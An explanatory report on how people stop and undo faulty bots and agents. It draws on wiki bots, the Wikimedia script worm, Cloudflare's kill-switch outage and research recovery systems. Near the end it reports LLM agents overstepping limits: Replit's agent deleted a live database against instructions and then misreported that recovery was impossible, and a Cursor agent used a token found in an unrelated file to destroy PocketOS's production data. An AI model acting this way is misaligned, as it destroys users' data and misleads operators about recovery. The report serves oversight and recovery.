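According to a review in The Signpost's *WikiSym 2013 retrospective* (2013), this figure is a median, and bots made the vast majority of their reverts within a minute of the bad edit. No other tool made these quick reverts during the outages.

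When the median time to revert damaging edits doubles, some edits can stay up far more than twice as long. Suppose ClueBot NG reverts two of five damaging edits within 30 seconds, and people revert the others after 5, 12 and 60 minutes. The median is 5 minutes. If the bot is down and people take 8 and 10 minutes to revert the two edits it would have reverted, the median rises to 10 minutes, but those two edits stay up at least 16 and 20 times as long.

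Editors reverted a smaller share of edits while the bot was down, but they eventually caught up, so the lasting harm was that readers saw vandalism in the meantime. *Building automated vandalism detection tools for Wikidata* (2017) cites *When the Levee Breaks* for the statement that vandalised articles get twice as many views when automated detection is offline.

The comparison assumes that vandals behaved much the same during the outages as at other times. A coincidence is less likely because there were four outages. A planned stop might do less harm than an outage, because an operator could ask volunteers to watch more closely.

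### How people come to rely on a bot

ClueBot NG only began reverting vandalism in November 2010, so during the 2011 outages many volunteers had recently been doing more of this work themselves. Stopping the bot several years later might do more harm.

*The Effect of Learning Machines on Online Community Governance* (Zheng, Mai and colleagues, 2021) compares 264 heavily vandalised English Wikipedia articles with their French counterparts over a longer period, from 2007 to 2018. The French Wikipedia never used ClueBot NG, so its articles suggest what might have happened on the English Wikipedia without the bot.

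The researchers reported that the bot cut the overall response time to vandalism by 84.9%, while people's response time rose more than threefold. The sizes of these effects are doubtful because the researchers used logarithms of the response times but appear to have read the results directly as percentages. Converted properly, the first figure would be a reduction of about 57%. The second would be an increase of about thirtyfold, which is hard to believe.

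Zheng and colleagues thought the bot had displaced and discouraged human vandal-fighters. But people may also have been slower to revert vandalism because the bot had dealt with the obvious cases and left them the difficult ones. If so, they could still revert obvious vandalism quickly during an outage, whereas if they had stopped watching, delays during an outage would be longer than in 2011.

Even a bot that makes mistakes may be worth keeping. Zheng and colleagues report that ClueBot NG detects about 40% of vandalism and wrongly reverts at most 0.1% of good edits. If 5,000 of 100,000 edits were vandalism, the bot would catch about 2,000 of them and wrongly revert up to 95 good edits. An editor who had seen several of the wrong reverts might want the bot blocked, but a block would leave people with about 2,000 more damaging edits to find.

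If a bug made the bot revert 5% of good edits, it would wrongly revert 4,750 of them, and blocking the bot would make much more sense.

### When all of Wikimedia's wikis stopped

A stop that covers a whole system also halts people and agents that have done nothing wrong. Automatic IP blocks can halt other bots that share an address with the malfunctioning one, and read-only mode halts nearly everyone.

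On 5 March 2026, Wikimedia Foundation staff were reviewing the security of user scripts, small programs that editors write to add tools to the site. The scripts run in an editor's browser and can act with that editor's permissions. According to participants in Wikimedia Phabricator's *User and site scripts are globally disabled* (2026), a staff member loaded hundreds of these scripts from an account with extensive permissions on Meta-Wiki, where volunteers coordinate work across Wikimedia projects.

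Staff accidentally set off dormant malicious code. It had been on the Russian Wikipedia since March 2024, according to AUSCERT's *Week in review* (2026), a newsletter from an Australian security organisation. The code was not an approved bot, but staff faced the same decision about how much to stop.

The script spread by copying itself into other users' script pages. Accounts with advanced permissions began posting a Russian message meaning "closing the project". The Signpost's *Single-page Edition* (2026) cites a count of about 3,996 modified pages and 85 affected accounts. *Wikipedia hit by self-propagating JavaScript worm that vandalized pages* (2026) quotes the foundation's statement that the code was active for 23 minutes. If it modified all those pages in that time, it averaged about 174 a minute, almost nine times the usual limit for a Wikipedia bot.

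To stop it spreading, the foundation made all its projects read-only for about two hours and turned off user scripts for most of the day. The read-only period may have been a little shorter, since an editor reported being unable to edit from 15:32 UTC and a copy of the status log in Pingoru's *Wikimedia incident* (2026) shows editing working again by 17:09, 97 minutes later. The log shows that the incident was closed shortly after midnight.

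The foundation repaired the pages without restoring an old copy of the database, so nobody lost saved edits. The Signpost noted that the only lost edits were those people had been unable to make. Some editors presumably made them later, but there is no way to count those who didn't.

Read-only mode also stopped vandals from editing, so losing anti-vandalism bots mattered less than it did in 2011. But volunteers could not repair vandalism saved just before the lock.

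The lock shut out ordinary editors, but it did not stop all editing. According to The Signpost, people watching Meta-Wiki during the shutdown could see compromised accounts still posting the message while staff reverted the damage by hand. On chat channels, some people feared a government attack.

### Should the stop have been narrower?

In Wikimedia Phabricator's *The wikis are currently read-only*, editors disagreed about the script shutdown. One wanted it limited to Meta-Wiki, because the problem had not affected other wikis and many people on those wikis needed scripts for their work. Another replied that if the attack reached a steward's account, it could put malicious code on every Wikimedia wiki. The first editor answered that the available code did not do that.

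Both arguments have some merit, but at different stages. Before staff knew what the script could do, disabling scripts on Meta-Wiki alone might not have contained it. Once they had read the code, there was less reason to keep scripts disabled everywhere, although someone still had to check the hundreds of other scripts that had run from the same account.

The Signpost concluded that the malicious script could disrupt the wiki but could not reach the database or the servers. The script also tried to load more code from an outside address that no longer existed. If the address had still worked, that code could have done much more harm, so the early caution was reasonable even though the actual damage was repairable.

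The foundation first restored site scripts, which run for everyone on a wiki, and then restored user scripts with new restrictions on loading material from other websites. These restrictions broke some tools, including two popular scripts for editing music articles and others that used outside map services, so the stop affected people who relied on those tools well beyond the day of the incident. Staff asked people to report broken tools but could not promise to support every outside site.

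### How a kill switch caused an outage at Cloudflare

Switching off software can also cause damage directly. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites and filters out attacks, turned off an internal testing tool. This caused an outage that lasted about 25 minutes and affected about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare served.

Cloudflare (2025) explained that its engineers were protecting customers against a newly disclosed security flaw in React, a widely used set of tools for building websites. This required its firewall to examine larger requests, which the testing tool couldn't handle. The tool was not needed at the time and had no effect on customers' traffic, so engineers turned it off with a kill switch.

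The firewall works through a list of rules. Most rules take a simple action, such as blocking a request, but a rule with the action "execute" runs another list of rules. Cloudflare had used the kill switch successfully several times, but never on an "execute" rule. When it first did, the switch correctly skipped the rule, but code later in the same program tried to read the skipped rule's results, found none and failed. Visitors to the affected websites got an error instead of a page.

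This bug had gone unnoticed for years. It affected only customers who used both an older version of Cloudflare's software and a standard set of firewall rules. The newer version, written in a programming language that prevents this kind of error, kept working.

Cloudflare's engineers followed their usual procedure, which sent the change to the whole network within seconds. Automated alerts led the company to declare an incident three minutes after the change, but engineers took another 21 minutes to reverse it. The reversal took effect everywhere within a minute.

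Cloudflare was introducing the larger request size gradually, but it sent the order to turn off the tool to all its servers at once. If it had sent the order to 1% of its servers first, about 0.28% of traffic would have failed at that stage, assuming the affected customers were spread evenly. The smaller failure might have taken longer to trigger an alert, but engineers could have waited because the tool was doing no harm.

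In an emergency, testing the switch on a few servers first gives the faulty agent more time to do damage. A company could have a fast route for urgent stops and a gradual one for everything else. Cloudflare planned to introduce changes to its settings gradually, run health checks on them and make them quick to reverse, including the changes it uses to respond rapidly to threats. Cloudflare (2025) described this work two weeks after the outage, as part of a programme called "Code Orange: Fail Small".

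The case for kill switches still holds after the outage. *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a post on a software reliability blog, defends them because systems will eventually behave in unexpected ways, and engineers then need controls they can change while the system is running. But engineers need to test a switch on each kind of action it can turn off, because a successful test on a rule that blocks requests would not have revealed the bug in "execute" rules.

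### When is it worth stopping a suspected agent?

Someone deciding whether to stop an agent often doesn't know whether it is faulty. A simple rule compares the likely cost of letting it run with the likely cost of stopping it. Let

- p be the chance that the agent is faulty,
- h be the net harm it does per minute if it is faulty, and
- b be the benefit lost per minute if it is stopped while working properly.

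Letting the agent run costs p × h per minute on average, and stopping it costs (1 − p) × b. Stopping is therefore better when

p > b / (b + h).

| Harm if faulty, compared with benefit if healthy | Stop if the chance of a fault is above |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 3 times as large | 25% |
| 10 times as large | 9% |
| 100 times as large | 1% |

For the category bot, b is very small because its proper work can wait a day, so weak evidence justifies a block.

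Stopping ClueBot NG requires stronger evidence of a malfunction. In the example with 100,000 edits, a healthy bot catches 2,000 damaging edits and makes 95 wrong reverts. With the bug, it still catches 2,000 but makes 4,750 wrong reverts. If a wrong revert is as bad as a missed damaging edit, the healthy bot has a net benefit of 1,905 and the buggy bot a net harm of 2,750. Stopping the bot is then better than leaving it running if the probability that it has the bug is above 1,905 / 4,655, or about 41%.

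These numbers are rough, and in a real incident people may have to guess all three. But the guesses often don't need to be precise. If half of the category bot's last ten edits are wrong, it hardly matters whether the threshold is 1% or 9%.

### Restart costs and waiting for evidence

The rule leaves out the disruption that restarting can cause. Google Cloud's slow recovery in one of its largest regions showed how serious this can be. Someone will have to stop and restart a faulty agent anyway, so the restart adds disruption only if the agent turns out to be healthy.

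When restarting an agent is very disruptive, it can be better to check for a fault before stopping it. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of being faulty, a faulty agent does ten times as much harm per minute as a working one does good, and restarting it is as bad as losing 30 minutes of its useful work. If a 2-minute check can establish whether it is faulty, letting it run during the check does as much harm, on average, as losing 6 minutes of useful work (0.3 × 10 × 2). Stopping it first loses the equivalent of about 22 minutes on average (0.7 × (2 + 30)).

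If the check takes 20 minutes, the harm is 60 if the agent keeps running and 35 if it is stopped first, so stopping first is better. The two choices do equal harm when the check takes about nine minutes. If restarting did no harm, stopping first would be better however long the check took, because 30% is well above the 9% threshold.

A wiki bot is usually easy to restart, so an editor can stop it and then investigate. Operators have more reason to make a quick check before stopping a trading program or a service that thousands of others depend on, because restarting it may be difficult.

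Stopping an agent carries a risk that the switch itself will fail, whether or not the agent is faulty. Cloudflare's testing tool was not harming customers, so even a small chance of a worldwide outage was a good reason not to turn the tool off everywhere at once.

### Wide and narrow stops

Read-only mode needs a different calculation, because everyone else loses the ability to edit even if the suspected agent is faulty. If w is what they lose per minute, the threshold becomes (b + w) / (b + h). For an agent whose harm would be ten times its benefit, the threshold rises from 9% to 55% if w is five times the benefit. If w is ten times the benefit, read-only mode does at least as much harm as the fault, even when the fault is certain.

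On 5 March, staff could see privileged accounts posting a strange message and had little doubt that something was wrong, but they didn't know how much harm the code could do. Possible damage to every Wikimedia wiki could justify stopping all editing for a while, but repairable damage to a few thousand pages on Meta-Wiki would be a much weaker reason.

Stopping one of an agent's tasks needs less evidence than stopping the whole agent because less useful work is lost. Cyberbot I, for example, had 16 tasks that people could switch off separately. Suppose the tasks are equally useful, and a faulty one does as much harm per minute as all 16 do good when they work normally. Switching off a suspected task is then better than letting it run if the chance of a fault is above about 6%. Switching off the whole bot also loses the work of the other 15 tasks, so it is better than letting the bot run only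 if that chance is above about 94%.

Switching off a single task works only if people know which task to suspect. If the bot is clearly malfunctioning and any of its 16 tasks could be responsible, switching off one at random has a 1 in 16 chance of stopping the damage, so the emergency switch is the better choice.

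## How are an agent's changes reversed when others have kept working?

Reversing a stopped agent's changes is easy if nobody else has touched the same data. If others have kept working, removing the agent's mistakes may also remove some of their work.

Wikis are relatively easy to repair because they keep every version of every page. When someone saves an edit, the software adds a new version and records who made it and when. A revert adds another version, so editors can also undo a mistaken revert.

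Suppose the category bot removes live categories from 1,000 articles before an administrator blocks it. On 880 of them, the bot's edit is still the latest. On 90, someone has since changed a different passage. On the other 30, a later edit overlaps with the bot's.

### The rollback button

The quickest tool is MediaWiki's rollback button, which takes one click and shows no preview. According to MediaWiki's *Manual:Reverts*, the button reverses the latest edits made by the page's last editor. In the example, rollback repairs the 880 articles that nobody has edited since the bot.

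On the other 120 articles, the button applies to the later editor's work. Someone who clicks it without looking would remove a good edit and bring back the bot's faulty version. According to Wikipedia's *Help:Reverting*, if another person edits the page just before the click, the software shows an error message instead.

The button also removes all of the last editor's consecutive edits. Suppose the bot correctly repaired a link on Monday and wrongly removed a category on Tuesday, and nobody edited the article in between. Rollback would undo both edits. This could happen often with a bot that does several tasks on the same pages.

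Rolling back 880 articles at 10 seconds each would take almost two and a half hours. Some editors use scripts that roll back everything on an account's contributions list. But if only 5% of the bot's edits were wrong, such a script would also reverse the correct 95%, unless someone first narrowed the list by time or edit summary.

Mass reverts can flood the feed of recent changes. Administrators can hide both the original edits and the reverts from the feed, though the help page reserves this for massive floods of simple vandalism. Hiding the reverts makes it harder for volunteers to notice mistakes in the clean-up.

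Rollback normally leaves only an automatic summary, which people may take as an accusation of vandalism. Wikipedia's rollback guideline allows editors to roll back a malfunctioning bot's widespread edits if they explain why somewhere suitable, such as a talk page.

### Undoing an edit beneath later ones

MediaWiki's undo function can remove a bot's edit from the middle of a page's history. It compares the versions before and after the edit, works out the opposite change, and applies that change to the current version. Programmers call this a three-way merge because it uses three versions of the text.

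In the article on the Portuguese village, for example, someone has updated the population since the bot's edit:

| | Before the bot | After the bot | Current version | After undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 412 | 412 | 398 | 398 |
| Category | Villages in the district | None | None | Villages in the district |

Undo reverses the bot's change by adding the category back, and it leaves the new population figure alone. The software shows the result in an edit window before saving, so the editor can correct it. Undo works on the 90 articles with a separate later edit as well as the 880, or 970 in total.

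On the last 30, the software reports that it can't undo the edit because of "conflicting intermediate edits". The later editor may have put a different category in the same place. Edits can also conflict just because they are close together in the text. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Offer old revision text when undo failed*, a user asked that the software show the old text when this happens, so people could copy the parts they need.

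Some of the 30 articles may need no repair because the later editor noticed the missing category and restored it, but someone still has to check. If each article takes five minutes, the 30 take two and a half hours, while undoing the bot's edits on the 90 takes 15 minutes at 10 seconds each. The help page warns that untangling several good and bad edits on one page can take hours, and suggests starting with the most recent bad edit and working backwards.

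A merge can also succeed and still leave an article wrong. Suppose a bot changes the village's population from 412 to 41,200, and an editor who sees the new figure changes "village" to "town" in the introduction. The two edits are far apart in the text, so undoing the bot's edit restores 412 without a conflict but leaves "town" in the introduction. The software compares text and can't detect that one edit was a response to the other.

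### Why restoring an old copy loses work

A simpler repair would be to restore each of the 1,000 articles to a snapshot, or saved copy, from just before the bot's edit. This removes the damage without any merging, but it also removes any edits people have made since. MediaWiki warns editors about this when they open an old version of a page to edit it.

| Method | Articles with the bot's edit removed | Articles losing later work | Articles left to repair by hand |
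|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback button | 880 | 0 | 120 |
| Undo | 970 | 0 | 30 |
| Restoring each article's old version | 1,000 | 120 | Up to 120, to put later work back |
| Restoring an old copy of the whole wiki | 1,000 | 120, plus every other page edited since | All of those pages |

All four methods give the same text for the 880 articles. A sensible repair would therefore use rollback where the bot's edit is the latest, use undo on the 90, and leave the 30 to a person's judgement.

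Delay makes the repair harder. Suppose the figures in the example describe the wiki one day after the bot's run, and every article has the same chance of being edited each day. Since 88% of the articles went a day without an edit, about 41% would go a week without one (0.88 to the power of 7), and the rollback button would work on only about 410 articles. But editors concentrate on popular articles, so that number would probably fall more slowly after the first few days.

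### Deleting pages that a bot created

If a bot created a page and nobody else has edited it, there is no earlier version to restore, so an administrator has to delete the page. MediaWiki has a bulk deletion tool called Nuke, which lists an account's recently created pages so that an administrator can delete many at once. By default, it can list pages created in the past 90 days.

On Wikimedia's wikis, the limit was 30 days, because Nuke searched the list of recent changes and that list went back no further. Wikimedia Phabricator's *[SPIKE] Investigate using the Revision table instead of Recent Changes for Nuke* describes an attempt to extend that limit. In 2024 a developer compared searching the recent changes with searching the full version history over about the same period. Both searches found 153 pages, the first in 0.19 seconds and the second in 0.14 seconds. Without a time limit, the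 search of the full history returned 500 pages, the maximum allowed, in 1.1 seconds. Another participant cautioned that the difference between the two short times meant little, but a search of older pages was clearly feasible.

Another reason for the limit, a participant in the discussion suggested, is that older pages are more likely to contain other people's edits. If a bot creates a faulty article and a volunteer rewrites it, bulk deletion removes the volunteer's version too. An administrator can restore a deleted page, but someone first has to notice that it was worth keeping.

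Nuke also doesn't reverse edits to pages that already existed. A user called mike.lifeguard+bugs asked Wikimedia's developers for one tool that could roll back an account's edits, delete its new pages and uploads, and reverse its page moves.

### Undoing a whole batch on Wikidata

Wikidata editors can undo a whole batch of edits with a tool called EditGroups. A batch is a set of similar edits that one account made around the same time, such as an import of population figures. According to EditGroups' *Reverting batches*, the process runs in the background, so the user can close their browser. The tool skips edits it has identified as already undone and tries to undo the rest.

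If a later edit conflicts with one of the batch's edits, the tool leaves the batch's edit in place and continues. Its developers reason that a conflict usually means somebody has already corrected the problem. That may often be true, but the later editor may have changed something else and left the error. If the example's 1,000 edits were a batch, the 30 failures would be worth checking.

EditGroups also counts how many of a batch's edits people have undone, which can reveal a fault that affects the whole batch. The count misses errors that people corrected with the rollback button or by hand.

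If a batch created or deleted Wikidata entries, only an administrator can undo it. EditGroups doesn't let anyone else undo even part of such a batch, because this could leave new entries with nothing linking to them. In *I need to reverse all Wikibase uploads/QIDs*, a user of the data-cleaning program OpenRefine described uploading the same items several times because it reported that the uploads had failed. Someone pointed them to EditGroups, and they requested the removal of six duplicate batches. On Wikimedia Commons, EditGroups can undo edits to existing files but not uploads, according to learn.wiki's *OpenRefine in general*.

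People may start a large import because they expect to be able to undo it, so it matters whether the undo tool works. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Create a Edit group extension*, the tool's developer described an outage that began around 25 March and had lasted about two months. People had tried 105 times to undo 74 batches, containing 93,735 edits in total, and had succeeded with only three batches. The developer worried that the tool's existence gave people the false impression that batches could be undone.

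Even when EditGroups is running, its permission to edit on someone's behalf can expire partway through a large batch. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *The EditGroups tool needs new maintainer(s)*, the developer added that the programs doing the reverts were sometimes killed, probably because they used too much memory. The developer asked for help maintaining the tool and thought its functions should eventually become part of MediaWiki.

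### Offsetting a change instead of erasing it

Restoring a snapshot and undoing an edit both bring back earlier data. Compensation is a new action that offsets an earlier one, and it can work even when others have since used the result. After the "flash crash" of 2010, for example, US exchanges cancelled many trades made at extreme prices.

Database researchers developed the idea for tasks that take hours or days. A database normally groups several changes into a transaction, which takes effect either completely or not at all. A transaction may lock the data it uses while it runs, so a long one can keep others who need that data waiting.

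Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting a long transaction into a series of short ones, which they called a saga. Other people's transactions can run between the steps. Each step T has a compensating transaction C that offsets it. If a saga has n steps, the database guarantees one of two outcomes:

- T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, if every step succeeds, or
- T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁, if the saga fails after step j.

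Tacnode's *What Is Saga Pattern?* explains that the compensations run in reverse order because a later step may depend on an earlier one. Suppose an agent opens a customer account and then places an order through it. If the repair closes the account first, it may be impossible to cancel the order.

A bank balance shows how compensation differs from restoring a snapshot. An agent wrongly adds $50 to an account holding $100, and the customer then withdraws $30, leaving $120. Restoring the old balance of $100 would erase the withdrawal and cost the bank $30. Subtracting the agent's $50 leaves $70, the balance the customer would have had without the mistake.

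Compensation is less exact if other changes depended on the faulty one. Suppose the bank pays 10% interest after the agent's mistake but before the withdrawal. The interest raises the balance from $150 to $165, and the withdrawal lowers it to $135. Subtracting $50 leaves $85, but the customer should have $80, because the bank also paid $5 of interest on the mistaken $50.

In *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, compensation deliberately leaves the effects of other transactions in place, even if they used the faulty data. The alternative is to cancel every transaction that depended on the mistake, directly or indirectly. For the bank, it may be better to subtract another $5 than to cancel a customer's withdrawal.

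Programmers have to design compensation for each application, because no general rule specifies how to offset a hotel booking or a salary payment. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* also recommends making each step safe to repeat, since a compensation can fail halfway. For example, running "Subtract $50" twice takes $100, whereas "Reverse deposit 8841 unless it is already reversed" has the same effect however many times it runs.

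### Retro: re-running what depended on a mistake

A more thorough repair would work out what everyone's later actions would have produced without the mistake. Lecture notes from the University of Washington call this selective replay. In the bank example, the system would delete the agent's deposit, recalculate the interest and repeat the withdrawal, which gives the correct $80.

Kim, Wang and colleagues, in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (2010), built a system called Retro that does this for a single Linux computer. They designed it to repair break-ins, but it can also undo an administrator's mistake. While the computer runs, Retro regularly saves copies of the files and records which program read or changed what. To repair the damage, it works as follows:

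1. The administrator identifies the bad action, such as an attacker's login.
2. Retro restores the files that the action changed and removes the action from the recorded history.
3. It finds the later actions that used those files and checks whether their inputs are now different.
4. It runs an action again only if its inputs have changed, then checks whatever depended on that action's results.

The check in step 3 saves a lot of work. Suppose an attacker adds an account to the computer's password file. Every later login reads that file, so a simple search for dependencies would treat every login as suspect. Retro checks whether the part each login used has changed. If Alice's entry hasn't changed, her login doesn't have to run again. In one attack, Retro repaired 1 process and 4 files, compared with 430 processes and 274 files without these checks.

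The researchers tested Retro on ten attacks and mistakes. Recovery from six needed no human help. In two, someone had to confirm that a conflicting login belonged to the attacker, and in the other two, people had to repeat some of their work by hand. The hardest case was a corrupted version of the program that handles remote logins. Every session since the attack had depended on it, so users would have had to repeat all of them. The researchers acknowledged this would be impractical on a real system.

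Recording so much information slows computers down and takes up disk space. A website for submitting conference papers ran 35% slower and produced 4 GB of records a day, based on its traffic just before a deadline. A computer that did nothing but rebuild the Linux system ran 89% slower, and a server sending out small files as fast as possible ran 127% slower. The last two workloads produced 100 to 150 GB a day. A 2 TB disk would hold more than a year of records for the conference site but only about two weeks for the others. If nobody notices a fault before the computer deletes the relevant records, Retro can't undo it directly.

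Re-running an action may also give a different result for incidental reasons. In one test of Retro, the attacker had created an account before the administrator created Alice's. With the attacker's account gone, re-running the command that added Alice would have given her a different ID number, and Retro would then have had to re-run everything she did. The researchers changed the command to try her original number first. An LLM agent would be much harder to re-run faithfully because it may choose different steps each time.

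If a person acted on faulty information, the computer can't repeat their decision for them. When a repair changes what a program would have displayed, Retro emails the user a comparison of the old and new output. On a wiki, the software could similarly notify the editor who wrote "town" that the population figure had been wrong.

### Repairing a website or several computers

*Intrusion Recovery for Database-backed Web Applications* (Chandra, Kim and colleagues, 2011) describes Warp, a related system from MIT that does this kind of repair for websites. Warp restores only the affected database rows, then repeats people's later actions, including what they typed and clicked in their browsers. The site can stay open during the repair. In tests on a wiki running MediaWiki, the recording needed for repairs reduced the number of requests the wiki could handle by 24% to 27% and took 2 to 3.2 GB of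 storage a day.

Warp can also apply a software fix retroactively. An administrator supplies the corrected code, and Warp re-runs the actions that used the faulty version, so nobody has to find each attack. For a buggy bot, the equivalent would be to run the repaired program on the old versions of the pages and then reapply everyone else's edits.

Reversing changes is more complicated when a fault spreads between computers. *Recovering from intrusions in distributed systems with DARE*, by Kim, Chandra and Zeldovich, describes an early prototype that extends Retro's method to several machines. It has to trace which messages between them depended on the bad action. Every machine must keep suitable records, which is difficult to arrange if different companies own them.

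### Experiments with later edits

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, November 2026) mainly proposes a way to classify agents' actions by how reversible they are, but it also reports tests of simpler recovery methods that don't require a full history of the system. The tests were run on files, the version-control program Git and the database program SQLite.

In the file experiment, an agent edited a text file, and in some cases someone else then edited it too. The researchers then tried three recovery methods. The first restored the whole original file. The second restored it only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. The third used a three-way merge, like MediaWiki's undo.

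| Later edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original text restored | Original text restored | Original text restored |
| In another paragraph | Later work erased | File left for a person | Agent's edit removed, later work kept |
| On the same line | Later work erased | File left for a person | File left for a person |

Each result was the same for all four test files. In a fourth scenario, the system couldn't save a copy of the file beforehand, so it blocked the agent's edit. With four files, four scenarios and three methods, there were 48 observations.

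The results closely match the wiki example. Restoring the whole file always removed the agent's mistake, but it also erased any later work by the other person. The two more careful methods never lost later work, though they left some files unrepaired. The experiment shows that these failures can happen, but its test files differed only in their characters and line endings, so it can't show how often they happen in practice. The researchers also made the later edits before recovery began, so they didn't test what happens when someone edits a file while the system is restoring it.

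### When undo removes the wrong person's work

Git, which programmers use to keep a history of their code, records each set of changes as a commit. The usual command for undoing an agent's commit moves the project back by one commit. In the study, this worked when the agent's commit was the latest. But when another contributor had committed afterwards, the command removed that person's commit from the history and left the agent's in place. The contributor's file was still on disk, so they could have committed it again.

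The same problem arises when someone clicks the rollback button on an article that another person has edited since the bot did. Undoing the last change is safe only if the agent made that change. When the researchers added a check for this, the system undid nothing and left the problem to a person.

The undo command also failed to fully reverse an agent's commit that completed a merge of two lines of work. It restored the files but lost the markers showing that a merge was in progress. Someone who compared only the files would have thought the recovery was complete.

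In an SQLite test, an agent created a table and another user added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database exactly to its original state but also erased the user's row. A check that only compared the database with the original would have passed. Waghmare and Sufi therefore recommend checking separately that the mistake is gone and that later work has survived.

They also tested a safer way to reverse a change to existing data. SQLite had already made the agent's change permanent, so the database's own rollback command no longer worked. But the researchers had saved the old value, and they restored it only if the agent's value was still there. For a bank balance that an agent had changed from $100 to $150, such a command might look like this:

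```
UPDATE accounts SET balance = 100
WHERE id = 7 AND balance = 150
```

If someone else has changed the balance to $120, the command finds no matching row and does nothing. If they have changed a different account, the command restores this account and leaves the other unchanged. It handled both cases as intended in the tests. The check can still wrongly pass if later transactions bring the balance back to $150, so a version number that increases with every change would be more reliable.

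### Undo systems for LLM agents

Several recent systems let LLM agents undo their own actions. GoEX, which Patil and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed in 2024, lets an agent act first and a person then check the result and undo the action if they don't like it. For actions that can't be undone, GoEX limits the damage, for example by restricting the agent's permissions. The paper mainly presents a design, so it includes little about how well undo works when others are using the same data.

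STRATUS, which Chen and colleagues presented in 2025, uses several LLM agents to repair faults in cloud services. If a repair leaves the service worse than before, STRATUS undoes it and tries something else. On two sets of test problems, it fixed at least 1.5 times as many faults as the best earlier agents. Its safety guarantee assumes that every action has a working undo and that only one agent makes changes at a time. The second condition avoids conflicts between the agents, but it doesn't protect the work of a human engineer who changes the same service during a repair.

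*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to help agents learn from actions they have undone. It saves a copy of the agent's surroundings before each action. When a reviewing model decides that the agent has gone wrong, the system returns to the latest copy that doesn't contain the problem. The agent keeps notes on why the attempt failed, but not claims about the current state that the rollback has made false. If the rollback undid picking up a key, for example, the agent could remember where the key was but not assume that it still had it. The method raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points.

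In those tests, each agent worked on its own task, so restoring an old copy didn't erase anyone else's work. On a wiki, the same method would erase everything other editors had done since the copy was made. The agent would need to undo its own edits one by one and leave any conflicts for people to resolve.

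## Which actions cannot be undone, and can that be known beforehand?

An agent can undo its own edits only if the old data still exists somewhere. Waghmare and Sufi give three conditions for restoring something exactly:

1. Someone saved the whole of the earlier state, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
2. Whoever does the repair already has the authority to put that state back, without needing another person's help.
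3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Any one of these can fail while the other two hold. If an agent deletes a folder that contains the only backup, there is nothing to restore. If a bot with administrator rights deletes a Wikipedia article, the wiki keeps the old versions, but an ordinary editor has to find an administrator to bring them back. If an agent posts a customer's medical record on a public page, its operator can take the post down within a minute, but anyone who read it still knows what it said.

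A revert on a public wiki may not meet the third condition either, because readers may already have used the wrong text. People still call such edits reversible because the remaining harm is usually small.

### Replit: a deletion that only looked permanent

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was testing Replit, a service whose LLM agent builds applications from plain-language requests. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted his live database. According to Fortune (2025), the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

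When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent answered that Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases and that the agent had destroyed every earlier version. In a 19 July post quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025), Lemkin reported that the agent was wrong and the rollback had worked.

The agent's answer was plausible. It explained that its command had dropped the existing tables, PC Gamer reported, and a database often can't restore a dropped table by itself. But Replit had its own backups. The Stack quoted a description of the rollback feature that includes "any database changes", and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said users could restore a backup with one click, according to NDTV.

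A backup existed and Lemkin had the authority to restore it, but the agent had told him otherwise. An operator who believed the agent might start rebuilding from scratch and let the backups expire. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge the agent. It is safer still to check the platform's own list of backups, or to try restoring one into a separate copy.

### PocketOS: backups that went with the data

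PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, an LLM agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's test environment. The company's founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened next in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent ran into a problem with login details and tried to fix it by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) on the cloud platform Railway. The agent found an access token (a password for programs) in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know it could also delete volumes. A single command deleted the volume, which held the live database, in nine seconds.

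Railway kept a volume's backups with the volume. As of February 2026, its documentation listed among the known limitations that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The newest copy that PocketOS could restore by itself was three months old.

The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from card payments, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment system went on billing some newer clients who were missing from the restored database.

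### How much did PocketOS get back?

Crane published his account on Saturday, more than 30 hours after the deletion. By then PocketOS was running on the old backup, with significant gaps, and Railway could not tell him whether it could recover the rest. Techzine reported that the company could not fully recover the data from recent months.

On Sunday, however, Crane posted that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had got the data restored within 30 minutes of finding out (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) described the data as restored "apparently in full". On Tuesday Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote for Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the customer was "back up with all their data". Cooper confirmed the 30-minute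 figure to ABC News on Wednesday.

The later statements deserve more weight. Crane had criticised Railway harshly and contacted lawyers, so he had little reason to exaggerate its success. Techzine's report closely matches his first post and probably describes the situation before the data was restored. Still, the claim that all the data was recovered comes from Railway, and none of these statements includes a count of the recovered records.

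The 30 minutes also began when Cooper and Crane made contact, but PocketOS was without its recent data from Friday afternoon until Sunday. As at Replit, a copy existed, but only Railway's staff could restore it from the separate "disaster backups" the company had stored at another site in case of fire or hardware failure. PocketOS presumably then had to merge the recovered database with the bookings that people had re-entered by hand since Saturday.

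### What a 48-hour delay protects

Railway's dashboard already waited 48 hours before deleting a volume, but the older route that the agent used deleted it immediately. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published a week after the incident, announced the same delay for both routes. Engineers call this soft deletion, because the platform marks the data for removal but keeps it for a while in case someone objects.

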